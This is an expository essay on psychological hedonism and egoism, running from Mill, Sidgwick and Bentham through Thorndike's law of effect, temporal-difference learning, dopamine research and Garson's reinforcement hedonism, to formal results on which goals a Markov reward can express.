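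Mill hoped that education would widen people's sympathies. In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he imagines someone who feels bound not to rob or murder but asks, "why am I bound to promote the general happiness?" Mill replies that any morality that makes demands on behalf of other people faces the same question. He answers that people have a natural desire to live in unity with others, and that upbringing, laws and public opinion can strengthen this desire until people can hardly imagine being happy at others' expense.

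In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. A miser, for example, begins by wanting money for what it can buy and ends up wanting the money itself. Mill says the same of virtue, and adds that people who love virtue for itself do more for the general happiness than those who don't. He doesn't expect them to think about the whole of mankind, and points out that most good actions are meant to benefit particular individuals.

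Scholars disagree about whether this leaves Mill an egoist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as both an egoist and a utilitarian, and explains his interest in shaping people's characters as a way of getting selfish agents to follow utilitarian standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* says that Mill rejected Bentham's view that narrow self-interest drives people, and believed that sympathy is part of human nature.

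Mill's own explanation is that people who desire virtue for its own sake desire it as part of their happiness. Liberty Fund's *Mill's Utilitarianism* objects that someone who wants to be virtuous because it will make him happier is not really virtuous, whether he regards virtue as a means to happiness or as part of it. The objection is good if "part of his happiness" describes his reason for wanting virtue. If the phrase means only that he would now be unhappy without virtue, he may desire it for its own sake, but then psychological hedonism is false of him.

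Mill also wrote that if education produces a feeling with no basis in human nature, people may lose it when they analyse where it came from. For example, a woman who discovers that she cares about strangers only because her school trained her to might decide to stop. Mill relied on people's natural desire for unity with others to prevent this, so education could only enlarge a concern for others that they already had.

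### Mill's proof

The fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* offers an argument that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. Mill warns at the start of the book that it is not a proof in the ordinary sense, because nobody can directly prove that an ultimate end is good. The argument runs as follows:

1. The only proof that something is visible is that people see it. Similarly, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
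2. Each person desires his own happiness.
3. Therefore each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. Therefore the general happiness is "a good to the aggregate of all persons".
5. People desire other things, such as virtue, music or money, only as means to happiness or as parts of it.
6. Therefore happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of conduct.

Critics have attacked almost every step. They point out that "visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire plenty of things that aren't worth it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) offers a reasonable defence. Mill calls desire evidence, which can fall short of proof, and if happiness were not worth desiring, all of humanity would have made the same huge mistake.

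The fourth step matters most here because it moves from each person's happiness to everyone's. Seth (1908), who defended Mill, complained that critics had "with one consent" accused Mill of a fallacy at this point. The usual charge is the fallacy of composition, which *J. S. Mill's “proof” of the principle of utility* (Atkinson, 1957) describes as an illicit move from each member of a collection to the collection as a whole. Every runner in a race wants to win, but it doesn't follow that the runners want everyone to win. Sidgwick made the same point about happiness. If A desires A's happiness and B desires B's, each desires a part of the general happiness, but this doesn't give anyone a desire for the whole.

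The philosopher F. H. Bradley told Mill's followers that they could read Mill's argument in either of two ways. On the first reading, everybody desires his own pleasure because everybody desires his own pleasure, which is trivial. On the second, everybody desires the pleasure of everybody else because everybody desires his own, which doesn't follow.

Mill explained the sentence in a June 1868 letter to Henry Jones, who had asked him about it. He said he had meant only that since A's happiness, B's and C's are each a good, the sum of all these must be a good. He said he had not meant that every person's happiness is a good to every other person, although he thought it would be in a good state of society and education.

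The letter answers the charge about the runners, since Mill's argument no longer depends on anyone desiring the general happiness. In the farmer's village, her 4 is a good, each neighbour's 2 is a good, and the total of 24 is a good. This assumes that goods can be added up and that only the total matters. An act that gave one neighbour 25 and left everyone else with nothing would then be better than sharing the stream. Mill accepted Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one, but that rule only requires equal amounts of happiness to count equally, whoever feels them, and doesn't require equal shares.

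Mill also changes his wording, calling each person's happiness "a good to that person" in the book but simply "a good" in the letter. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, argues that this difference is important. Something is a good to the farmer, in Mill's sense, if it contributes to her happiness. Her neighbours' happiness may not be a good to her, but it can still be good, and Sayre-McCord thinks Mill's argument gives her a reason to admit this. If she thinks relief from her own headache is good because headaches hurt, she should think the same of relief from a neighbour's.

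Roger Crisp, another scholar of Mill, takes the letter to show only that Mill never meant to prove that the general happiness is an appropriate end for each individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also denies that Mill was trying to derive utilitarianism from egoism. On its reading, he assumed that prudence aims at one's own happiness and that morality, which is impartial in a way prudence isn't, therefore aims at happiness as such.

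This is the most plausible version of the argument, and it would explain why Mill spends so little effort on the fourth step. But impartiality is then one of its premises. Even if the farmer accepts the whole argument, she has learned only that sharing the water would do more good, and she will still divert the stream if only her own pleasure can motivate her.

### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

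Sidgwick rejected psychological hedonism, so he could accept that the farmer might share her water out of concern for her neighbours. He wanted to know whether she had more reason to do that than to look after herself. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he concluded that both courses are rational and that reason gives no way to choose between them.

One principle, which Sidgwick called rational benevolence, is that the farmer should aim at the good of all. He held that one person's good is no more important, from "the point of view of the Universe", than the equal good of another. The other principle, rational egoism, is that she should aim at her own greatest happiness. Sidgwick thought this was just as reasonable, because the distinction between one person and another is real. The farmer will live only her own life, so it makes sense for her to care especially about how it goes. He called the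 conflict between the two principles the dualism of practical reason.

He offered an argument to persuade egoists to become utilitarians, but it works only on some of them. If the farmer says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, she has to admit that a neighbour's equal happiness is equally good. But if she says only that she ought to pursue her own happiness, she has not claimed that it matters to anyone else, so the argument does not apply to her. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad later described an egoist who would be even harder to persuade, one who agrees that other people's happiness is as valuable as his own but holds that each person is obliged to produce good experiences only in himself.

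Sidgwick also examined whether duty and self-interest always coincide in practice. He found that legal punishment, the opinion of neighbours, and the satisfactions of conscience and sympathy usually make it in a person's interest to do their duty, but not always. A just God could guarantee the match by rewarding virtue after death, as Gay and Paley believed. But Sidgwick did not think moral philosophy could prove that such a God exists, and the first edition of his book ended with the word "failure".

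His problem is therefore broader than Bentham's. Disproving psychological hedonism would show that people can act for the general happiness, but they would still have a reason not to when doing so requires too great a sacrifice. A psychological hedonist has the further problem that, on their view, no one will act on an argument about what is best unless they expect pleasure from doing so.

### Whether the utilitarians assumed benevolence

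The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *Sources of the Self* (1989) that writers such as Bentham and the French philosopher Helvétius relied on moral convictions that did not fit their own theory of human nature. They believed that relieving anyone's suffering is noble, and that a person who sees the world without superstition will want to do it. But in their theory, the only motives are desires for pleasure and aversions to pain. They could therefore describe their devotion to mankind as one taste among others, but could not explain why it was better. Taylor traces their convictions partly to Christian charity, which these writers believed they had left behind.

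Their own solutions give him some support. Gay's requires a God who wants everyone to be happy. Bentham's penalties serve the general good only if whoever designs them aims at it, and Mill's schools need teachers and lawmakers who already care about strangers. All three explain how a benevolent authority could get selfish people to behave well, but not where such an authority comes from if everyone is selfish.

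The charge is only partly fair to Mill. He believed in natural sympathy, so he did have a motive to offer, and in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* he says that impartiality is part of the meaning of the principle of utility. A critic can ask why anyone should accept that principle, but Mill had said at the start that ultimate ends can't be proved directly, and every other moral theory also has to start somewhere. A review of Taylor's book in The New York Review of Books allows that faith in impartial benevolence may be compatible with a secular picture of human beings as creatures craving satisfaction. The two are compatible, but people's craving for their own satisfaction does not give them a reason to satisfy anyone else.

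The charge is more serious for Bentham. He said that he was as selfish as any man, but that in him selfishness had somehow taken the shape of benevolence. This is consistent with his theory, since a man can enjoy making other people happy. But it means that reformers exist by luck, and Bentham could not say that someone whose selfishness did not make him benevolent was wrong about what to want.

Bentham's best defence is that selfish people can have reasons to set up impartial laws. Suppose the eleven villagers draw lots every year for the land at the top of the stream. Each villager can expect 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45 a year, if the winner always diverts the water, and 24 ÷ 11, or about 2.2, if the winner always shares it. Before the draw, all eleven egoists would vote for a penalty on diverting, without needing to care about one another.

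But this works only because the villagers don't know who will get the land. If one farmer owns the land for life, she loses 1 every year under the penalty and will vote against it. Her ten neighbours can outvote her if they have votes. Slaves in Bentham's time could not vote, and a slave owner who never expected to be a slave had no selfish reason of this kind to support abolition.

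## From felt pleasure to a learning signal, 1898 to 2016

Bentham and his critics disagreed about whether people want anything besides pleasure, but both treated pleasure as something a person might aim at. At the end of the nineteenth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave it a different role in his studies of how animals learn. Although he could not find out what a cat was aiming at, he could see whether it repeated an action that had gone well.

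### Thorndike's law of effect

In experiments he reported in 1898, Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and put food outside. A cat could open the door by doing one particular thing, such as pulling a loop of string. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it pulled the loop by accident. Thorndike then put the cat back and timed it again. Over many trials, the useless movements disappeared and the cat's escape times fell, usually gradually. A cat that had worked out how the door opened would have improved suddenly, so Thorndike concluded that his cats had learned without understanding.

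Thorndike called this the law of effect. In his 1911 version, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Psychologists have disputed and amended the law, partly because punishment does not simply reverse the effects of reward. But Barto (2019) treats it as the basic principle of reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning*, a memoir of his forty years in the field.

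Bentham explained actions by the pleasure people expect from them, so a woman goes to a concert because she expects to enjoy it. Thorndike explained them by past results. His cat pulls the loop because food followed the last time it did so, and it need not expect anything. The two theories can predict different behaviour when the cat knows that the food outside the box has gone bad. If it pulls the loop to get the food, it should stop at once, but if it has only a connection between box and loop, it should keep pulling until the results change that connection.

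Thorndike also needed a way to tell what satisfies an animal without knowing how it feels. He defined a satisfying state as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to bring about or keep. This definition keeps the law from being trivial, as long as an observer can apply it without checking whether the response was strengthened. If cats go after fish in the kitchen, Thorndike can predict that fish will also teach them to pull loops. If "satisfying" meant only "whatever strengthens a response", nothing could refute the law, just as nobody could deny Mill's claim that people desire what they find pleasant.

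### Turing's pleasure and pain machine

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a machine that learns from pleasure and pain. The machine has a table that specifies what to do in each situation, but some entries are blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it picks an action at random and enters it provisionally. A pain signal erases all provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent.

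Suppose the machine controls a cart that has to get through two junctions. Its table has no entry for either, so it enters left for the first and right for the second on trial, and the cart runs into a wall. The pain signal erases both entries. Next time it tries left at both, the cart gets through, and the pleasure signal makes both entries permanent. The pleasure signal only changes the table, and the machine does not predict pleasure or choose a turning in order to get it.

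Turing's rule also makes every provisional entry permanent at once, whether or not it helped. If the cart had made a pointless detour before reaching the exit, the detour would have become permanent too. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called this the credit assignment problem. When a reward follows a long series of actions, the learner has to work out which of them deserve the credit.

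Turing did little more with the idea before he died in 1954. That year, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley used a digital computer to simulate a network that learned by reward, but within a year they had moved on to recognising patterns. Barto thinks that many researchers then stopped studying learning by reward without noticing, because they confused it with learning from corrections. A pupil who is told that the answer was 7 can move her answer towards 7, but a pupil who is told only that she got two marks out of ten has to try something else and see whether the mark improves. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who built a well-known learning network in 1960, compared their method to a boss looking for a better worker by trial and error, although their network learned from the correct answers.

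A reward is a score, and whoever gives it doesn't need to know the right answer, or even what the learner did. Barto compares this to a film critic who judges a film purely by its effect on other viewers. Pleasure is similar in this respect, since a meal can disappoint someone who doesn't know how the cook should have made it.

### Klopf's hedonistic neurons

Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, proposed in 1972 that each neuron in the brain is a hedonist. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. Some signals excite it, making it more likely to fire, and others inhibit it. Klopf treated excitation as the neuron's equivalent of pleasure and inhibition as its equivalent of pain. He suggested that synapses change strength according to a small-scale version of the law of effect. If a neuron fires and excitation soon follows, it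 becomes more likely to fire again when it receives the same signals.

Klopf described the hedonistic neuron cautiously. The *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983) quotes the preface to his 1982 book, in which he put "seek" and "avoid" in quotation marks and promised to explain this behaviour mechanistically. He added that he had not demonstrated the theory and that testing it would take difficult experiments on neurons.

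Klopf also thought that scientists had paid too much attention to systems that keep something steady. A thermostat does nothing once the room is warm enough, but a system that maximises something always continues to seek more of it. He argued that intelligence depends on maximising systems. Bentham's account of human beings is similar, since it implies that no amount of pleasure would leave a person with nothing more to want.

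In the late 1970s the Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing. The university hired Andrew Barto as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton, who had been writing to Klopf as an undergraduate, joined him as a graduate student. They expected to find that earlier researchers had explored learning by trial and error thoroughly, but it had received little attention, and they spent the following decades studying it. Barto later also studied whether networks of self-interested units could learn to cooperate.

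In the preface to their 1998 textbook, Sutton and Barto recall settling on the idea of "a learning system that wants something". They call this a "hedonistic" learning system and say the idea is now called reinforcement learning. But they explain wanting as adapting behaviour to maximise a special signal. By that definition, a program wants the signal if training makes the program better at getting it, whether or not the program has anything like a desire. Psychological hedonists mean more than this when they say that people want pleasure.

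### Learning from changes in a prediction

Sutton's main contribution in these years was temporal-difference learning, a general method for learning before the reward arrives. It generalized a technique that Arthur Samuel had used in his draughts program in the 1950s. The program scored each position it might reach and adjusted its scoring so that the current position's score came closer to the scores of positions a few moves later. It could therefore learn that a position was bad well before it lost the game.

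The learner keeps a prediction of future reward for each state, which is the value function from earlier. When it moves from one state to the next, it calculates an error:

δ = R + γV(new state) − V(old state)

Here R is the reward the learner has just received, V is its prediction and γ is the discount factor. The error δ (delta) is positive if the outcome is better than predicted and negative if it is worse. The learner then moves its old prediction part of the way towards the new information.

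Suppose a light is always followed by a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the learner's prediction for the light is 0, so when the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the learner corrects half of each error, its prediction for the light rises to 0.5. The next time, the juice produces an error of only 0.5, and the prediction rises to 0.75. Eventually the light predicts the whole reward and the juice produces no error. The error now occurs when the light comes on, because nothing predicts when that will happen, and it equals 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If no juice follows the light, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

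These errors can also teach the learner how to act. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole. Its only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell. One part learned to predict the penalty, and the other used changes in that prediction to learn how to act. A push that made a fall less likely could therefore become more frequent straight away, even if the pole fell later for some other reason.

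### Dopamine, wanting and liking

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded neurons that release dopamine in monkeys receiving drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or other cue announced the juice, the burst came at the cue, and the juice itself no longer changed the neurons' firing. If the juice failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that Sutton's error follows the same pattern, with 1 corresponding to a burst, 0 to no change and −1 to a dip.

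The match is impressive because Sutton had not designed his method to fit these recordings. The recordings are further evidence that dopamine does not measure pleasure, since a monkey presumably still enjoys juice it expects.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Wanting is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, and liking is the pleasure of getting the reward. He found that rats with almost no dopamine would not eat, even when food was within reach, but still licked their lips when he put sugar in their mouths. According to Garson, Berridge links wanting to a dopamine pathway and liking to receptors for the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals.

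In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge showed that animals can want something they have never liked. They taught rats that a metal lever appeared just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition. Every previous squirt had been unpleasant, so no past pleasure could have strengthened their interest in the lever. This result is hard to explain with a simple version of the law of effect. It also supports Berridge's view that dopamine makes things attractive in the present, whereas the prediction-error account holds that dopamine mainly drives learning.

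The separation matters for psychological hedonism because a hedonist thinks people want things for the pleasure they expect. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of their medicine, L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. They do so without greatly enjoying it, and may know that they don't enjoy it much. Berridge thinks repeated drug use can also make an addict's dopamine system oversensitive, so that the addict still wants the drug long after the pleasure has faded. Garson regards these cases as a problem for hedonism but not a refutation. Someone who expects a little relief still expects something, and Berridge told him that he knew of no well-documented case of a person strongly wanting something while expecting no pleasure from it at all.

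### Whether learning by reward makes motives selfish

Even if people don't always aim at pleasure, they might be selfish because of how they acquired their aims. In "An Empirical Basis for Psychological Egoism" (1964), the American philosopher Michael Slote argued that egoism could follow from the kind of learning theory that was then popular among psychologists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

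1. People start life with a small number of basic drives, such as hunger and thirst, and all of them are selfish.
2. People acquire their other motives through reinforcement, the strengthening of a response by its results. A motive takes hold because acting on it has helped to satisfy a basic drive.
3. These acquired motives continue to depend on the basic drives, and would fade if they no longer helped to satisfy them.
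4. So a person cares about others only because doing so has served his selfish drives, and only for as long as it does.
5. Motives that depend on selfish drives in this way are selfish at bottom.

For example, a baby might grow fond of his father because his father feeds him. Slote claimed that if the psychological theory was true, egoism would rest on evidence about how people learn, and philosophers could not dismiss egoism as a confusion. He did not claim to have proved the theory.

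The psychology is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which eighteen-month-old children crossed a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, without being asked or rewarded, even when it meant leaving a new toy. Rewarding children for helping seemed to make them less keen to help afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect from the law of effect. But the children's parents may have praised them for helping in the past, so these experiments don't establish that the desire to help is innate. The third premise is also doubtful, because Mill's miser still wants money when he doesn't intend to buy anything with it.

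The more basic problem is the last step of Slote's argument. Egoism is a claim about what people ultimately desire, but Slote's premises are about where desires come from and what sustains them. If the boy now wants his father to be well for his father's sake, how he acquired that desire doesn't change what he wants.

Hugh LaFollette accepts much of Slote's psychology but draws a different conclusion. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, he agrees that people don't keep up activities that never satisfy them, and quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that any adequate explanation of behaviour must include the law of effect. But he distinguishes the motive for an action from its consequences. A woman who cooks a special dinner to please her husband will probably feel pleased herself. Her pleasure will make her more likely to cook for him again, but it does not follow that she cooked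 the dinner to get it.

LaFollette's main example is a person who enjoys meat but becomes convinced that eating it is wrong. At first she stops eating it out of duty and finds this hard. If she keeps going, the new diet becomes a habit, and she comes to enjoy it. If she never comes to enjoy it, LaFollette predicts that she will eventually go back to meat, and will either feel guilty about being weak or persuade herself that the arguments were bad. He concludes that moral education should concentrate on getting people to enjoy acting well, since telling them to fight their inclinations won't work for long.

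This explains how self-interest can matter so much to behaviour without being everyone's motive. But the prediction is too strong. Some people look after a sick relative for years and find it exhausting throughout. LaFollette could say that they get some satisfaction from doing what they think is right, or that they would feel worse if they stopped. Both may be true, but the more kinds of satisfaction he counts, the harder his prediction is to disprove.

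Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, look for a position in between. They classify desires both by what they are about and by the mechanism that produced them. Learning by reward, which occurs even in sea slugs, evolved because it helps the animal that learns. They therefore call it a selfish mechanism, and say that a desire for someone else's good learned this way is altruistic but has a "taint" of egoism. It's hard to see why the taint should matter morally. Hearing also evolved because it helps the animal that hears, but that doesn't make it selfish to run towards a cry for help.

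Reward may also produce helpful behaviour without producing a desire to help. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett (2015) argue that people sometimes help out of habit because helping was rewarded in the past. A man whose parents praised him for holding doors open may still hold them for strangers without thinking of the strangers or himself. He is then acting neither selfishly nor altruistically.

### Garson's two kinds of hedonism

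Garson thinks Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain govern mankind is ambiguous. On the traditional reading, inferential hedonism, people arrive at all their other desires by inference from the desire for pleasure. A woman wants her friend to recover because she believes the recovery will please her. On the other reading, reinforcement hedonism, she may want the recovery for its own sake, but this desire lasts only because it is associated with pleasure, and she doesn't need to have any beliefs about that association.

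Suppose she learns that her friend will move abroad after recovering, and becomes convinced that the recovery will bring her no pleasure. If inferential hedonism is true, she should stop wanting it as soon as she draws this conclusion. Reinforcement hedonism allows her to go on wanting it, although her desire will fade if the recovery brings her no pleasure for long enough.

Garson applies reinforcement hedonism only to ultimate desires. The commuter's desire for a punctual train, for example, needs no pleasure of its own to persist. He compares a person's ultimate desires, some innate and others acquired, to a population under natural selection. Those associated with pleasure survive and the rest die out. He admits the comparison is loose, because desires don't reproduce.

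An obvious difficulty is that people keep some desires all their lives without satisfying them. A monk may never stop wanting sex, and many people hope for world peace. Garson replies that it can be pleasant just to imagine getting what one wants, and that this pleasure can also keep a desire alive. It can even sustain a desire that would be unpleasant to satisfy. A man may enjoy planning revenge for years while knowing he would feel terrible if he took it.

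Garson partly agrees with both Butler and Bentham. He holds that people can desire things other than pleasure, as Butler argued, but that pleasure still controls which of those desires they keep.

He draws his evidence from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who thinks that rats and people have two systems for controlling behaviour. One consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and responds to the body's needs. The other represents goals and how to reach them, and can easily adopt goals that are bad for the body. Pleasure and pain connect the two systems by raising the value of goals that suit the body and lowering the value of goals that don't.

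In one experiment, Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it feel sick several hours later. The rat's body now associated sugar water with nausea, but the rat still valued the drink and went to get it. When it tasted the sugar water again, it felt sick immediately and soon stopped wanting it. The rat's goal changed only after it experienced the taste and the nausea together.

The experiment suggests that an unpleasant feeling can remove a desire directly, without the animal first having a desire about its own feelings. But an inferential hedonist could say that the rat wanted a pleasant experience, expected one from the sugar water, and learned it was wrong. Garson accepts that Dickinson's results fit either kind of hedonism. He thinks they support his own kind only because there are separate reasons to reject inferential hedonism.

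### Why altruists might make better parents

His main reason is an evolutionary argument that Sober and Wilson gave in *Unto Others* (1998). Natural selection has made most parents care for their children, and it could have done so in two ways. It could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, or it could have given them ultimate desires only for their own pleasure and made it pleasant to look after children and painful to see them suffer.

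Sober and Wilson think that evolution could have produced either design equally easily, because both use beliefs and desires. They also think that both use about the same amount of energy, since wanting someone else to eat should take no more effort than wanting to eat. But they argue that the altruistic design is more reliable, because an altruistic mother helps her child once she believes that he is in trouble, while a hedonistic mother also has to believe that helping him will make her feel better. If each belief forms on 99 occasions out of 100, independently of the other, the altruist will help 99% of the time and the hedonist about 98%.

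The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that natural selection doesn't always find the best design, so altruism could be the better one and still not have evolved. He also argued that the hedonist's extra belief might be fixed so deeply in her mind that no evidence could change it. She would then never doubt that helping her child will make her feel better, and would be just as reliable as the altruist.

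Garson accepts Stich's first point and treats the argument as strong evidence rather than proof. In reply to the second, he says the hedonist still has one more part that can fail. A mutation might prevent the fixed belief from developing in a few parents, and even a tiny disadvantage can matter over thousands of generations. This is true, but the argument then depends on a difference nobody has measured. It also assumes that both designs were equally easy to produce, which is questionable. Animals probably felt pain long before any of them could think about another animal's welfare, so a design that uses pain may have been easier to evolve.

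Sober and Wilson's argument might seem to count against reinforcement hedonism too, since a mother whose love for her baby fades when the baby brings her only misery is less reliable than one whose love doesn't depend on pleasure. Garson answers that the two parents Sober and Wilson compared differed only in what they wanted, so it was reasonable to assume that they used the same amount of energy. A brain that maintained its desires without using pleasure would need different machinery, which might use more energy. This shows that Sober and Wilson's argument can't simply be reused, but it gives no reason to think that pleasure would be a reliable way of keeping parents devoted.

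### Objections to reinforcement hedonism

Some philosophers may object to calling a theory hedonism if it allows people to care about others for their own sake. Garson replies that what matters in hedonism is that our concern for others depends on how it makes us feel, or how we think it will make us feel, and would disappear if that link broke. Both of his versions meet this condition, so he thinks both deserve the name. This use of the word is reasonable, but it leaves out what made the older theory disturbing. Bentham's egoist would let his neighbour starve if doing so gave him more pleasure, whereas a person with an ultimate desire to feed his neighbour might not.

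A second worry is that the theory is trivial, since it would be true by definition if "pleasure" meant whatever sustains a desire. Garson admits he has no exact definition of pleasure and expects neuroscience to supply one. But he says Berridge's work on addiction already lets us describe a desire that persists for a reason other than pleasure. If drugs can strengthen wanting by acting on the dopamine system, without liking or expected liking, then reinforcement hedonism could turn out to be false, so it isn't true by definition.

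Garson takes most seriously the objection that pleasure may be only one of several things that maintain desires. Someone who always felt miserable after helping at a homeless shelter would probably stop wanting to help eventually, but it's much harder to believe that nothing except pleasure could ever keep a desire going. Garson says that he has no argument against other mechanisms and that only evidence can settle the matter. He recommends his view to hedonists as a way to keep their main intuition without the problems of the traditional theory, but this gives people who never shared that intuition no reason to accept his view.

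Garson also says it would count against his view if a dopamine signal were found to strengthen a desire and, by a separate route, cause pleasure. The two would then regularly occur together, but the pleasure would not strengthen the desire. Some neuroscientists believe that something like this is true, though Garson does not think the evidence is decisive. If reinforcement learning programs such as the can-collecting robot feel no pleasure when they receive a reward of +1, they show that the strengthening does not require pleasure in every kind of system.

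## The reward hypothesis since 2004 and its formal conditions

Sutton's hypothesis, read literally, is the representation claim that a designer can write any goal as a reward. For years most researchers in reinforcement learning took this for granted. More recently, several have tried to prove or disprove it, and whether it holds depends heavily on what counts as writing a goal as a reward.

### A reward for any behaviour

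Suppose the can-collecting robot ignores the cans and drives in circles around a table. A designer can represent circling as a goal by giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot does what a circling robot would do in its current state, and 0 otherwise. The robot can get at most 1 per step, and it gets 1 at every step if it keeps circling, so circling is optimal.

The same recipe works for any policy that assigns one action to each state, even a pointless one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call the representation claim "rather trivial" if a reward only has to make a chosen policy optimal.

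Hedonism becomes trivial in a similar way if whatever a woman does counts as what she expected to please her most. In both cases, someone observes the behaviour and then invents a quantity that it maximises. The designer has to know the whole circling policy before she can write the reward, so the reward can't help the robot work out what to do. Bowling and colleagues make the related objection that defining goals by behaviour leaves little role for intelligence beyond carrying out the policy.

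The claim has more content if the designer first states her preferences, including which kinds of behaviour she would accept, and the reward must then fit those preferences.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible sequences of events. Alice must convey it to Bob through a Markov reward, which depends only on what happens at the current step. For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward can express.

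A simple case needs only two states. Suppose that a robot passes through two corridors in turn, over and over, and can keep to the left or the right in each. Alice doesn't mind which side it chooses as long as it chooses the same side in both, so that people know where to walk. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b in the first corridor, and c and d in the second. Ignoring discounting, the four policies earn these totals on each round:

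- left in both corridors: a + c
- right in both corridors: b + d
- left and then right: a + d
- right and then left: b + c

Alice wants each of the first two totals to be higher than each of the last two. This is impossible because each pair adds up to a + b + c + d. If she makes both consistent policies optimal, the mixed policies become optimal too. Discounting doesn't help, because it only shrinks c and d by the same factor. Abel and colleagues' own two-state task requires a different action in each state, which is the same problem with left and right swapped in one corridor. They also mention a robot on a grid that has to keep moving in one direction, whichever it picks.

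If Alice rewarded only keeping left, the robot would behave acceptably. But a robot that always kept right would then earn less reward than one that switched sides, even though Alice thinks always keeping right is better.

Another of their examples concerns an action in a state the agent never reaches. Alice might want the robot to be one that would sound the alarm in a fire, even if there is never a fire. If there never is, no reward can distinguish this robot from one that would do nothing, because both go through the same events and collect the same rewards.

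These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues wrote a program that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task if one exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The share of sets without a reward depends on the environments they chose, and random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about.

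### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues examine which goals a Markov reward can represent. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does over some period. Because the results of actions are uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which assign a probability to each history.

In their notation, A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ∼ B means that they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If t is a single step of experience, t·A is that step followed by A. The axioms are:

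1. Completeness. For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. This rules out goals on which some options cannot be compared.
2. Transitivity. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. This rules out preferences that go round in a circle.
3. Independence. A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. This rules out letting an outcome that is equally likely either way affect the choice.
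4. Continuity. If A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. For any A, B and t, with γ(t) between 0 and 1, [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A. This rules out goals on which an earlier step changes which of two futures is better.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when every outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the preferred of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility.

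Independence is the condition that people most famously break. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices like these. In the first, a woman can have £1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she can have an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people choose the certain million in the first case and the chance of £5 million in the second. But 89% of the time her choice makes no difference, because she gets £1 million either way in the first case and nothing either way in the second. In the other 11%, both cases offer her the same options, so independence requires her to choose the chance of £5 million both times or neither time.

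The fifth axiom is easier to understand in terms of utility, where u(A) is the utility of A:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, A is better by 6. When the same step comes before both and γ(t) is 0.5, the difference shrinks to 3. A smaller γ(t) can shrink it to zero, but the difference can never change sign. Alice's preferences about the corridors break this rule, because she prefers left in the second corridor if the robot kept left in the first, and right if it kept right.

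Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

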